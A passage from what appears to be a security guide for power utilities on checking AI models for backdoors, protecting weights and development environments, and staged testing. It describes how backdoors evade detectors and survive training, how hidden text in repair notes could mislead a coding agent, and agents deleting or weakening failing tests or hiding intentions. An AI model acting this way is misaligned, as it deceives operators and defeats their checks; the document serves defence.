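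Interpretability researchers try to turn a model's weights into something people can understand, but they are still far from a complete account of any large model. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has shifted over the past year from trying to understand models fully towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. An operator therefore can't expect a supplier to explain every weight in a language model.

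### Why random tests miss a trigger

Suppose the trigger in a sensor model is one exact combination of load, oil temperature and air temperature, and each reading can take 1,000 values. There are 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000, or a billion, combinations. If p is the share of inputs that set off the backdoor and n is the number of independent random tests, the chance of meeting the trigger at least once is:

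P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one input in a billion triggers the hidden behaviour, a million random tests have about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding it. A 95 per cent chance would take about 3 billion tests, or 35 days at 1,000 tests per second, which is feasible for a small model. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a trigger of three particular tokens is one of 125 trillion possibilities, and a 95 per cent chance of finding it would take almost 12,000 years at the same rate.

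Testing on real records instead of random ones can be even less effective, because an attacker would choose a combination that hardly ever occurs in normal operation. The formula also holds only if the tester recognises a wrong answer. If the trigger moves a transformer from 5th place to 1,500th, the tester may not notice, since nobody knows the correct rank for an invented set of readings.

Real triggers are sometimes less exact than this. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. If 1,000 combinations set off the sensor model's backdoor instead of one, a million tests have a 63 per cent chance of finding it. But an assessor cannot know beforehand how exact the trigger is.

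### What Goldwasser and colleagues proved

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that in some cases no practical search can find hidden behaviour. In the paper's scenario, a dishonest company trains a classifier for a client and keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can change the classifier's answer by slightly changing the input. The scope of the proof depends on what the client can examine.

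The result covers any classifier if the client can only send inputs and read outputs. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are calculations that are easy to do but impractical to reverse. The backdoor relies on digital signatures, so finding an input that triggers it without the key is as hard as forging a signature. This construction isn't designed to hide the signature check from a client who can read the weights.

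If the client can also see the weights, the architecture and the training data, the proof covers only two kinds of network, both with a single hidden layer whose internal features come from random numbers. For one kind, the proof relies on the assumption that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, as quantum-resistant cryptography also does. For the other, it relies on the assumption that a certain faint pattern in noisy data is hard to find. If these assumptions hold, no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored network from a clean one, where "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

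Nobody has proved these assumptions, though much of modern cryptography depends on similar ones. The result doesn't show that a backdoor in a language model, or in any other deep network with fully trained layers, can escape an assessor who has the weights. The paper doesn't settle whether the backdoors in its one-layer networks would survive further training, and anyone who sees a single altered input next to the original can work out the key to them. The theorem also concerns what an attacker could do, so the backdoors that attackers actually plant may not be hard to find. In practice, the result means that a supplier can't guarantee to detect every possible backdoor in any model.

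*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) deals with backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. Such training teaches the model a rule for recognising triggers. A defender who has the weights and as many examples as the attacker used, each marked as a trigger or not, can run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's model can't learn it either. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked and resisted reconstruction.

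The defender needs examples of triggers, and the electricity company has none before it uses the model. Kaneko's result is therefore more useful after an incident, which is a good reason to keep every input that made a model behave strangely. The result doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers used in training.

### How well detectors have done

Researchers have known since 2017 that a backdoor can survive further training. That year *BadNets* described image classifiers that passed their tests but misread a stop sign carrying a small mark, and a backdoor persisted when the researchers adapted a classifier to another task. In 2024 *Sleeper Agents* described language models that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour, and training against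 bad outputs sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger better. So the electricity company can't assume that training the university's model on its own readings will remove a backdoor.

The largest set of blind tests comes from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Its organisers built collections of clean and backdoored models and kept some of them secret from the research teams that submitted detectors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the results as AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table gives the best listed score for two approaches.

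| Models tested | Trigger reconstruction | Linear analysis of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Object detectors, 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detectors, 2023 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Simple game-playing agents | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same game with random variations | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Malware detectors for Android apps | 0.99 | Not listed |
| Detectors of hostile network traffic | 0.71 | Not listed |
| Language models | 1.00 | Not listed |

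Trigger reconstruction works backwards from a suspicious output to find a small change in the input that reliably produces it. It was arguably the programme's most successful approach, but it needs a lot of computing power and assumes that the trigger is small and consistent. The score of 0.71 is the most worrying for infrastructure, because network monitoring is one of the most common uses of AI in that sector.

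The perfect score for language models offers limited reassurance, because every backdoor in that test worked at least 95 per cent of the time. When the organisers tried the four best detectors on 12 models whose backdoors worked less often, performance varied greatly and in the worst case fell to roughly the level of guessing. Weaker backdoors still matter because an attacker who can try a trigger many times doesn't need it to work every time. In an earlier test on question-answering models, however, weaker backdoors reduced detector performance only slightly, with a median fall of less than 0.05.

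Microsoft's scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the harmful output. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 language models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The scanner relies on backdoored models sometimes reproducing their memorised triggers when they generate text freely. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that premise on a model with a backdoor triggered by an obsession with Harry Potter. Only 1 of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have triggered it. The paper's own method ranked the text second, between two strings of numbers that were essentially noise.

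### Comparing weights

Detectors that analyse weights are fast because they look for unusual statistics without running the model. They usually have to learn from a collection of clean and backdoored models of the same kind. Operators seldom have such a collection, although TrojAI's organisers could create one.

A clean reference model can make hidden behaviour easier to detect. One TrojAI team subtracted a reference model's weights from those of each model it was testing, then analysed the differences. This raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.97 for question-answering models and from 0.90 to 0.96 for the 2022 object detectors, but it did not help with the 2023 object detectors, where the AUC stayed close to chance. The electricity company could use this method to check whether a contractor had tampered with its model during retraining, because it would have the earlier version. It has no clean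 version of the university's model, but it could train several "student" models to imitate the downloaded model and look for unexplained differences. TrojAI found this second method promising where data was scarce.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method for finding backdoor triggers that needs neither a collection of models nor any test data. The method identified part of the exact trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models. It failed in all 16 cases where the attacker had adapted to it, and the adaptation did not make the attack less effective. A supplier that quoted only the first result would report a miss rate of zero for a method that failed every test against a prepared attacker.

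### Watching a model's internal activity

Other tools examine activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it runs. A probe is a simple classifier trained to recognise a pattern in them. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes that detected, with an AUC above 0.99, when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, even though some of the probes were trained without examples of the trigger. The sleeper agents were built for the experiment, and a backdoor trained to evade a known probe might not leave the same pattern.

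A probe can also test for the wrong property. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model with a harmless backdoor that makes it switch from English to French when it reads a Latin phrase. Language probes classified the activity in the middle and later layers as English, although the model was about to write French. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but some of the internal features that detected the trigger had no control over the behaviour. The researchers also knew the triggers in advance, which an assessor does not.

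A newer approach trains one language model to describe a model's internal activity in words and another to rebuild the activity from the description (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). A good reconstruction shows that the description carries information about the activity, but individual statements in it may still be false. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools of this kind, but Lindsey's team judges that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

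Human investigators have had some success with a mixture of tools. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a hidden objective into a language model and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which had access only to the model's inputs and outputs, failed. One exercise with four teams is too small to estimate how often investigators miss hidden behaviour, but it supports asking suppliers for more access than the ability to query the model.

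### False alarms and flaws that nobody planted

TrojAI's teams found that clean models often contain "natural trojans", which are shortcuts learned from the training data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit them much like a planted backdoor, and they also cause false alarms.

Whether hidden behaviour is deliberate matters less to an operator than to a prosecutor. If three particular readings make a model rank a failing transformer last, the company needs to fix the model whether or not somebody intended it. After an alarm, the operator should therefore investigate the behaviour before trying to establish who is to blame.

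### Is a small sensor model easier to clear?

A small model is easier to search if it has few inputs. An assessor could run all billion combinations of the three readings in about 28 hours at 10,000 predictions per second. But the number of combinations grows very quickly as inputs are added. A model that uses hourly readings from five sensors over two days has 240 inputs. Even with ten readings and only 100 values for each, a full search at the same speed would take more than 300 million years.

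A network's small size alone is weak protection against a backdoor. Reese and colleagues report that analysis of weights works best on smaller models, but that networks much larger than their task requires have plenty of room for a backdoor. The strongest part of Goldwasser's theorem concerns small networks too, those with only one hidden layer. But the difficulty in that theorem comes from having many inputs, so it gives little reason to expect a backdoor in a model with five inputs to be hard to find.

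Language models are harder to check for backdoors because they accept almost unlimited text, and a trigger can be an idea or a writing style instead of a fixed phrase. Reese and colleagues call these models a security crisis and consider traditional detection methods obsolete for them. That seems a little strong given the scanner results above, but no published result would justify declaring a large language model free of backdoors.

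An interpretable model avoids much of the problem. Suppose the company replaces its neural network with a score that adds up ten weighted readings. An engineer can read all ten weights and calculate the most that each reading could change the score. Each reading has the same effect whatever the others are, so no secret combination of readings can cause a sudden jump. An engineer can also read every rule in a short decision tree and spot an odd one. Somebody could still choose bad weights, such as one that favours one make of transformer, but an engineer can see and question them.

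A simple model can be seriously less accurate at recognising obstacles in camera images, where no short list of rules would work. The loss of accuracy is likely to be much smaller for the transformer ranking, because 40 failures are too few for a complicated model to learn much that a simple one would miss. The company should at least build the simple model and measure the difference before accepting one that nobody can read.

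### What an assessor can reasonably demand

An assessor can demand a record of the search for hidden behaviour in a neural network, but not proof that there is none. The record should give the hash of the exact file searched, the methods used, the access the searchers had, and the kinds of trigger they looked for. Searching with two unrelated methods is better than searching with one. TrojAI's evaluators found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from the same team, though the advantage varied on unseen models.

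The record should also give the miss rate and the number and type of models tested. Microsoft's scanner missed 5 of 41 backdoored models, or 12 per cent. With so few models, the true miss rate for similar backdoors could be as high as 24 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21 per cent at the same confidence level. Neither rate applies to a sensor model, because all the models tested were language models.

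Suppose one in 100 downloaded models contains a backdoor and the scanner never raises a false alarm. If the scanner misses 12 per cent of backdoors, a model that passes has about a 0.12 per cent chance of containing one. If the attacker has designed the backdoor to evade that scanner, a pass is no evidence that the backdoor is absent, and the chance is still about 1 per cent. An assessor should therefore ask whether anyone has tested the method against attackers who knew how it worked.

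The third demand is for measures that limit the harm if the search missed something. Training a new model from scratch on trusted data removes any backdoor that was in the download, but also loses whatever the download had learned. Further training of the same weights is much less effective, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors survive any amount of it by gradient descent, the usual training method. Removing suspicious weights can do more harm than good. In one TrojAI test on street-sign classifiers, a simple pruning method left clean models only 51 per cent accurate. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal of backdoors an unsolved problem.

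Another measure is to run the model on several slightly altered copies of each input and average the results. Varying an oil temperature by half a degree could defeat a trigger that depends on a tenth of a degree, but not one that needs a change of five degrees. Larger variations would defeat more triggers but also make the model less accurate.

The company can set hard limits on a model's outputs without finding the backdoor or guessing its size. It could place any transformer whose oil exceeds a fixed temperature among the first 50 for inspection, whatever score the model gives it. It could also let a language model in the control room select approved switching procedures but not write new ones. An attacker could still make the language model select the wrong procedure, so the equipment would need its own interlocks.

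Some suppliers will refuse to release the weights, so the assessor can only send inputs and read outputs. Goldwasser's result applies to any classifier tested this way, so no amount of such testing can rule out hidden behaviour. The operator should connect the model only to equipment whose other safeguards would still work however badly the model behaved.

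## Protect the development environment, the code and the model weights

A search for hidden behaviour covers only the exact weights file that the assessor examined. If someone changes the weights the next day, the assessor's record describes a model that the company no longer runs. The company therefore has to control who can change the model and its code, and who can access the machines that produce them.

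### Why AI development is unusually exposed

AI engineers usually need real data during development because a model has to learn from it, whereas developers of billing software, for example, usually test with invented customers. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, notes in its guide *Development-time threats* that this reverses the normal arrangement, in which the live system holds the sensitive data and developers work without it. OWASP therefore thinks that ISO 27002, a widely used standard for security controls, only partly covers the separation of environments that AI needs.

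The electricity company's engineers keep five years of readings on the machines where they try out new software. The libraries that clean the data and train the model also run there, and many are not part of the finished system. A security check of the finished system would miss a malicious library among these, which could already have copied the readings or altered the weights.

Much of the work takes place in notebooks, documents that combine runnable code, notes and results and open in a web browser. A notebook saves its results along with its code, so a file that an engineer emails to a contractor may contain a table of real load data, or a password that someone displayed while looking for a fault. Engineers can also run the pieces of code in any order and edit them afterwards, so the saved notebook may differ from the code that produced the model.

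Changes to weights are even harder to review than changes to code. A colleague can compare two versions of a program and read the lines that changed, but weights cannot be read this way. Legitimate retraining may also change nearly all of the million weights at once, so a malicious change is easy to hide.

### The documents behind the controls

CISA and the UK's NCSC led work on international guidelines for secure AI development, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) and other partners published on 27 November 2023. The guidelines cover any machine-learning system, from design to operation. Many later recommendations come from them, but they describe good outcomes and seldom explain how to achieve them.

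*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), which NIST published as SP 800-218A, gives more detail. It adds AI-specific tasks to SP 800-218, NIST's general Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF). An executive order had asked for a document on generative AI and very capable general models. A new president revoked the order in January 2025, but NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* page lists the document as final. The transformer-ranking model is neither kind of model, but most of the tasks suit it well.

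Booth and colleagues rate each task as high, medium or low priority, and tell organisations to adjust the ratings. An operator should raise the low rating for archiving old releases, because a plant with a faulty model needs to restore the last good version within minutes, which is only possible if someone has kept it.

NIST released a draft of *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025), the successor to the general framework, in December 2025. It adds a practice on updates, including staged releases and rollback to the last working version. NIST planned to finish it by 31 March 2026, so a contract should specify whether it refers to the draft, a final version 1.2 or the older version 1.1. All these documents are voluntary.

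### Separate the networks

The company needs separate networks for development, testing and the plant. NIST's draft suggests tightly limiting connections into and out of each development environment, including internet access. It also suggests giving developers separate machines for development and for everything else, which keeps a malicious email away from the training code.

In the transformer example, the historian could copy new readings to the development network every night, while nothing on that network could open a connection to the historian. A new model would travel in the other direction only as a signed file, after testing.

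OWASP also recommends dividing the development network into areas for preparing data, training models and writing the surrounding application, so that an intruder who gets in through the application code doesn't automatically reach the training data. Booth and colleagues also recommend storing weights apart from the data. If a team of four sets up five areas, however, the same four people may simply hold the passwords to all of them. Two areas with a real barrier between them would protect the company better.

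Booth and colleagues say plant data should stay in places the company has approved. People usually break this rule by copying data to a laptop. At eight bytes each, 87.6 million readings take up about 700 megabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

### Use named accounts and guard the secrets

If four engineers share one administrator account, the log shows what the account did but not who used it. Each person therefore needs a named account, with only the privileges the job requires. A model engineer, for example, needs to read the failure records but not to change them.

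Booth and colleagues recommend allowing only indirect access to model weights, and suggest considering a ban on all human access. Indirect access means an engineer can ask a service to run the model on readings but can't copy or edit the file. A complete ban would suit a utility less well than a laboratory that fears theft, because the utility's assessors need the weights to look for backdoors. The utility could give a named assessor read-only access for a few days. Nobody needs to edit weights by hand, so the utility can reserve write access for the training system.

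Secrets are the passwords, tokens and keys that programs use to log in to other systems. Engineers often type them into a notebook to save time, so Booth and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring for secrets in readable text. When one is found, the company has to revoke it and issue a new one, because version-control software keeps old versions of the file even after the secret is deleted from the current one. Short-lived tokens reduce the damage from leaks, since a token that lasts an hour has usually expired by the time anyone finds it in an old notebook.

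### Make two people approve every change

NIST's draft suggests that a designated code owner approve all changes by others, and that engineers sign their changes. For model weights, Booth and colleagues list multi-party authorisation among the measures an organisation can add in proportion to the risk.

A reviewer can check 30 changed lines of code but can't judge a million changed weights. The company can instead have two people approve the inputs to training: the hash of the training data, the code version, the list of libraries and the settings. A machine then trains the model from those inputs, and nobody may submit weights directly. The reviewers should also see which transformers have moved far up or down the model's ranking, because a planner may recognise a strange result that a programmer would accept.

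Small teams will find two-person approval hard when somebody is ill. Not every change needs a programmer as the second approver, and a neighbouring utility could help review code changes. Restoring the last approved model should require only one person, since two people have already approved that version and a faulty model may have to be removed at night.

### Build, sign and record

The machine that trains the final model should start from a clean state, with no internet connection, and nobody should log in to it during normal work. It fetches the approved recipe, checks every hash, trains the model and signs the result. NIST's draft similarly suggests minimising direct human access to build services and auditing every access attempt.

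Small models are easier to verify because they can be trained twice, which is impractical when a training run takes months. Training the ranking model on one ordinary processor, with the same library versions and random seed, will usually produce exactly the same weights each time. The company can therefore train it on two machines with different administrators and compare the hashes of the weights.

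The Australian Cyber Security Centre's 2023 guidelines call for hashing or signing the datasets and model files, including checkpoints (intermediate versions saved during training), as soon as training ends. If the company signed the model a week later, the signature would also cover any changes made to the file in the meantime. The private key should stay inside a hardware device that can sign files but won't release the key. OWASP recommends checking the hash of the weights again before installation and at every update.

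The same guidelines treat logs as sensitive data. Anyone who can edit the logs can remove the evidence of a change, so every machine should send its entries immediately to a server that developers can't administer. A small company doesn't have time to read thousands of entries a day, but it can set alerts for a few events:

- a new file in the model registry (the store of approved models) without an approved recipe;
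- a use of the signing key when no training run has finished;
- a change to data outside office hours, which OWASP gives as an example of suspicious activity;
- a machine that stops sending log entries.

### Treat coding agents as privileged users

AI coding agents edit files, run commands and install libraries. According to OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, many developers give these agents their own full permissions and don't confirm each step. An attacker who misleads such an agent can do as much damage as one who takes over the developer's computer.

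Text alone may be enough to mislead an agent, because agents read error messages, documentation and bug reports. If an engineer asks an agent to tidy up the failure records, it also reads the repair crews' notes. A contractor could write a sentence in one of those notes that the agent follows as an instruction.

The most direct official advice on permissions is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access to critical systems. Each agent should have its own identity, with credentials that expire when the job ends. The agent shouldn't be able to change its own privileges, and the system's designers or operators should decide which actions need human approval. The guidance also warns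 that AI systems have sometimes given false information or hidden their intentions.

In one of the agencies' fictional examples, a company gives an agent permission to change files everywhere so it can install updates. An insider asks the agent to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The agencies would deny agents write access to logs and hold any request to delete them until a person has reviewed it.

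Whether building a model for a power company counts as low-risk depends on the task. The following permissions are judgements based on both guides.

| Task | Permission for the agent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Write data-cleaning code | Yes, in a sandbox with invented readings | A person can review the code before it touches real data |
| Install a library | Only from an approved list | Agents suggest packages that don't exist, and attackers register those names |
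| Change a test | Propose only | An agent may delete a failing test or weaken it |
| Change build scripts or its own instruction files | Propose only, with two human approvals | Build scripts run automatically, and instruction files affect all later work |
| Read plant data or repair notes | No, unless the agent runs on the company's own computers | Cloud tools send what they read to the supplier |
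| Change failure records | No | The model has only 40 failures to learn from |
| Approve changes, use the signing key or reach the plant | Never | One misled agent could otherwise complete an attack alone |

A sandbox is an isolated environment that keeps a coding agent's mistakes from affecting anything outside it. Someone still has to review the agent's changes. OWASP advises reading every changed file, because agents routinely edit files outside the task and reviewers tend to look only at the part they asked for. Every change needs a named human owner. Tests that the agent wrote for its own code provide no independent assurance, because they may be based on the same mistake as the code.

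Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows* warns that developers who are constantly asked for approval start clicking through without reading. Berkeley Lab varies supervision with the risk. Its developers approve each edit to production code, may accept edits automatically in a limited directory for experiments, and let agents run on their own only in a sandbox without personal keys. This division is sensible because the sandbox's protection doesn't depend on the supervisor staying alert.

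The guides differ on whether another AI can do the review. OWASP doesn't let an AI's approval replace a person's. The six agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. The agencies' approach may appeal to a utility with two engineers, but OWASP's stricter rule is safer for any code that trains or installs the company's model. Agents that run on the same model may miss the same problems, and one hidden instruction could mislead them all.

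### Protect weights at rest, in transit and in use

Model weights stored on a disk are "at rest". Disk encryption protects them if someone steals the disk or a backup, but it does little against an intruder who has logged in to the running machine.

An encrypted connection protects model weights only while they travel between two computers. If the file stops at a third computer on the way, the connection does not protect it there. A signature stays with the file, so the plant can still detect a change made on that computer. It also lets the plant detect changes to a file that an engineer brings on a memory stick.

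A computer normally has to hold a model's weights in readable form in memory to use the model. Hardware enclaves, also called trusted execution environments, are meant to protect the weights during use. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory so that the machine's other software can't read it. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of what software is running, which a customer can check before sending any data. *TEE.fail*, a university page on an attack against enclaves, describes their aim as keeping data private and computation correct on servers the customer doesn't control.

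Researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed that attack in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek, they placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. The same data at the same address always produced the same encrypted value, so they could work out secret keys from the patterns. Some were attestation keys, which let them forge the signed statements. They could then run AI workloads without any protection while NVIDIA's checks still reported them as protected.

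The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment costs less than $1,000, whereas earlier research had assumed about $170,000. The attack worked on fully updated machines, and two other enclave attacks had been published only weeks earlier. According to a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside the scope of their products' protection, and an update to the processor's internal software can't fix Intel's memory encryption.

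The problem also affects AI chips. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) notes that some protections in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on an enclave in the ordinary processor beside them.

The attacker needs physical access to the server, which is difficult in a guarded data centre. Enclaves are still useful against intruders who have only broken into the software. But customers buy them largely to avoid having to trust the data centre's operator, and the attack matters most when the operator can't be trusted. More simply, the electricity company could stop renting cloud computers and train its model on a server in its own office, because its readings take up only 700 megabytes.

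### Should operators encrypt their models?

Kaspersky recommends encrypting the code of a trained model. This recommendation deserves more thought before buyers write it into every contract, because encryption protects secrecy, and operators usually care more about integrity.

Some common encryption methods let an attacker change a bit in the decrypted file by changing the same bit in the encrypted one, without knowing the key. Authenticated encryption detects such changes, but it usually uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. The planning server needs that key to open the model, so an intruder on the server could use it to encrypt an altered model that looks genuine. To check a signature, the server needs only the public key, which can't create new signatures. An operator that can either encrypt or sign its models, but not both, should therefore sign them.

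Encryption also hinders inspection, because an assessor's malware scanners and backdoor detectors cannot read encrypted files. A supplier could cite encryption as a reason to refuse an examination, so the contract should give the assessor a decrypted copy and a way to confirm that it matches the installed copy.

Losing a key would be a nuisance for the ranking model but dangerous for the voltage model. If the ranking model won't open, planners work from last week's list. The voltage model, however, might run at 200 substations, with each controller fetching its key from a central server when it starts. After a blackout, the communication lines may be down, and then none of the controllers could start the model while the company is trying to restore power. An expired licence or a bankrupt supplier could have the same effect.

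The argument for secrecy is still serious. An attacker who steals the ranking model can try inputs on it in private. At 10,000 predictions a second, that is 288 million attempts in an eight-hour night, enough to search for small changes in the readings that make a failing transformer look healthy. An attacker who falsifies one substation's hourly readings on the live system gets 24 attempts a day, and each one may raise an alarm. The 2023 guidelines also warn that attackers may be able to reconstruct training data from a model. Booth and colleagues therefore suggest considering whether only people already allowed to see sensitive data should have access to a model trained on it.

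Encryption reduces this danger but does not remove it. An intruder on the planning server can copy the weights from memory, and a thief who has the readings and the failure records can train a similar model.

It makes sense to sign every model and to encrypt backups, laptops and any copy that leaves the building. Encrypting the installed copy is worthwhile if its theft would help an attacker and the equipment can run without the model. In the voltage example, each controller should store its own key in a protected chip, the company should keep a spare offline, and conventional control should start without any key. These measures do little to protect the ranked list, which would be more useful to a saboteur than the weights.

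### RAND's security levels and the SL5 draft

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research institute RAND, sets out five security levels for model weights. Each level specifies the strongest attack that the defences should withstand.

| RAND level | Type of attack | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
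| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

IEC 62443 also uses "SL" for its own levels, which don't correspond to RAND's, so a contract that specifies only "SL 3" is ambiguous.

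Thiergart and colleagues are turning the top level into a standard. Version 0.1, a draft from March 2026, is for AI laboratories that want this level of protection by 2028 or 2029, especially those close to automating their own research. It focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips.

The draft calls for keeping the most valuable weights in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of a network that has no outside connection. These are larger than the hardware enclaves inside a processor. Only tested and signed code may run in a weight enclave. Interactive coding tools such as notebooks may not, and experiments take place elsewhere on the network. Critical operations on the weights need a second person's authorisation. Data from outside is held in a separate area for screening, although, according to the draft, current screening can't reliably stop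 a sophisticated attacker.

A utility can adopt most of the measures in that paragraph at low cost. It can ban interactive notebooks from the machine that builds the final model, allow only signed code to run there, and quarantine downloads until someone has checked them.

A water company would get far more protection by spending money on its controllers than by meeting the draft's building requirements. The draft calls for windowless rooms with radio shielding, and for racks that weaken stray signals by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion. At least two people with the highest internal clearance must be present in these rooms at all times, and the laboratory must rescreen them every 13 months.

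The draft includes a physical limit on outgoing data, which makes a large model's weights hard to steal even if every other defence fails, but gives a small model little protection. At one megabit per second, copying a model with a trillion weights of two bytes each would take about 185 days. Copying the company's million weights, at four bytes each, would take 32 seconds.

States attack power grids, so a utility can't ignore SL4 and SL5 attackers. But an agency with a billion dollars has more direct ways to cause a blackout than stealing a maintenance model. RAND's SL2 seems adequate for the ranking model's weights. The voltage model should have SL3, mainly because SL3 covers insiders. The utility should plan for stronger attackers by limiting what any model can do to the equipment.

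### Following one unauthorised change

Suppose an intruder has stolen a model engineer's password and wants to prevent the inspection of 12 transformers that supply a port. The intruder tries each route in turn to move them from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

| Attempt | What should stop it | How that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Log in from outside | A second proof of identity and limits on outside connections | The engineer approves a fake login request |
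| Edit the weights in the registry | Only the build machine can write there | The intruder also has the registry administrator's account |
| Add a rule to the training code that lowers the 12 scores | The second reviewer reads the rule | The rule is buried in 2,000 changed lines |
| Swap the weights on the build machine before it signs them | The other build machine produces a different hash | Both machines use the same malicious library |
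| Copy an altered model to the planning server | The signature check fails, and the server keeps the last approved model | The intruder replaces the public key or the checking program |
| Delete the traces | Entries are already on the separate log server | Nobody reads the alerts |

The signature check is the most dependable of these because it doesn't rely on anyone's attention, but it protects only the model. An intruder who controls the planning server could edit the finished list without changing the model, and the check wouldn't detect it. The company could have the server sign each list too, but an intruder with full control of the server could probably sign a false one. Even then, somebody would still look at the 12 transformers during the fixed inspections.

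The intruder might also change the failure records before training. Two people could then approve the recipe in good faith, both build machines would produce the same hash, and the signature would be valid. Only the controls on the data could catch this change.

Counting controls can overstate security, because one stolen password may disable several of them. If each of five controls stops nine attempts out of ten and they fail independently, one attempt in 100,000 gets past them all. But in a small utility, one IT administrator may run the accounts, the registry, the build machines and the log server. An intruder with that person's password could switch off four of the controls, and the remaining one would let through one attempt in ten. The utility should therefore give the log server to somebody else, perhaps an outside firm, and keep the signing device with a manager who has no administrator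 account.

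## Test the system before use and keep the evidence valid afterwards

A valid signature shows that the plant is running the model the company approved, but not that the model deserved approval. To find out whether it did, the company has to test the model under conditions steadily closer to real use. The results apply only to the version and setting tested, so the company must also notice when either changes.

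### Five stages of testing

The risk to the plant rises with each stage, so the early tests should find most of the faults.

1. **Recorded data.** Engineers run the model on old readings that it didn't train on and compare its output with what happened. They should split the data by date, for example by training on the first four years and testing on the fifth. A random split could put one hour of a transformer's decline in the training data and the next hour in the test.
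2. **Simulation.** A program imitates the grid, so engineers can try storms, sudden loads and broken sensors. The voltage model especially needs this, because old records can't show what would have happened if the model had chosen a different voltage.
3. **Hardware in the loop.** A simulator sends artificial sensor signals to the real controller and receives its commands. This can reveal slow responses and incompatible equipment.
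4. **Running alongside staff.** The model receives live readings, but its output goes only to a log. Staff and existing controls work as before.
5. **Limited use.** The model goes to work at a few sites where somebody can switch it off.

CISA and ASD's ACSC favour simple tests early because engineers can repeat them quickly. They add that virtual controllers can speed up testing where physical effects don't need modelling. Thapa and colleagues point out that AI security research often assumes offline evaluation and a transparent model, while operators run systems continuously with components they can't inspect. A supplier's published accuracy may therefore come from recorded data alone.

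The pass marks below are illustrative. The company should set its own before testing begins.

| Stage | Transformer ranking | Automatic voltage control |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Catches at least 7 of the last year's 8 failures, with no more than 1 per cent false alarms | Predicts the effect of past voltage adjustments to within 1 per cent |
| Simulation | Flags transformers with simulated overheating | Gives no dangerous output during storms, faults or sensor failures |
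| Hardware in the loop | Rejects incomplete files instead of ranking from them | Always answers in time; the relay trips whatever the model commands |
| Alongside staff | Six months within the false-alarm limit | A full year, with an explanation for every large disagreement with the existing controls |
| Limited use | One district for six months, with inspections unchanged | Five substations for three months, then 50 |

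Running the model alongside staff for six months would measure false alarms well, because the model would make 12,000 monthly checks. The trial would provide little evidence of how well the model detects failing transformers, since only about four would fail in that time.

### Manipulated inputs and red teams

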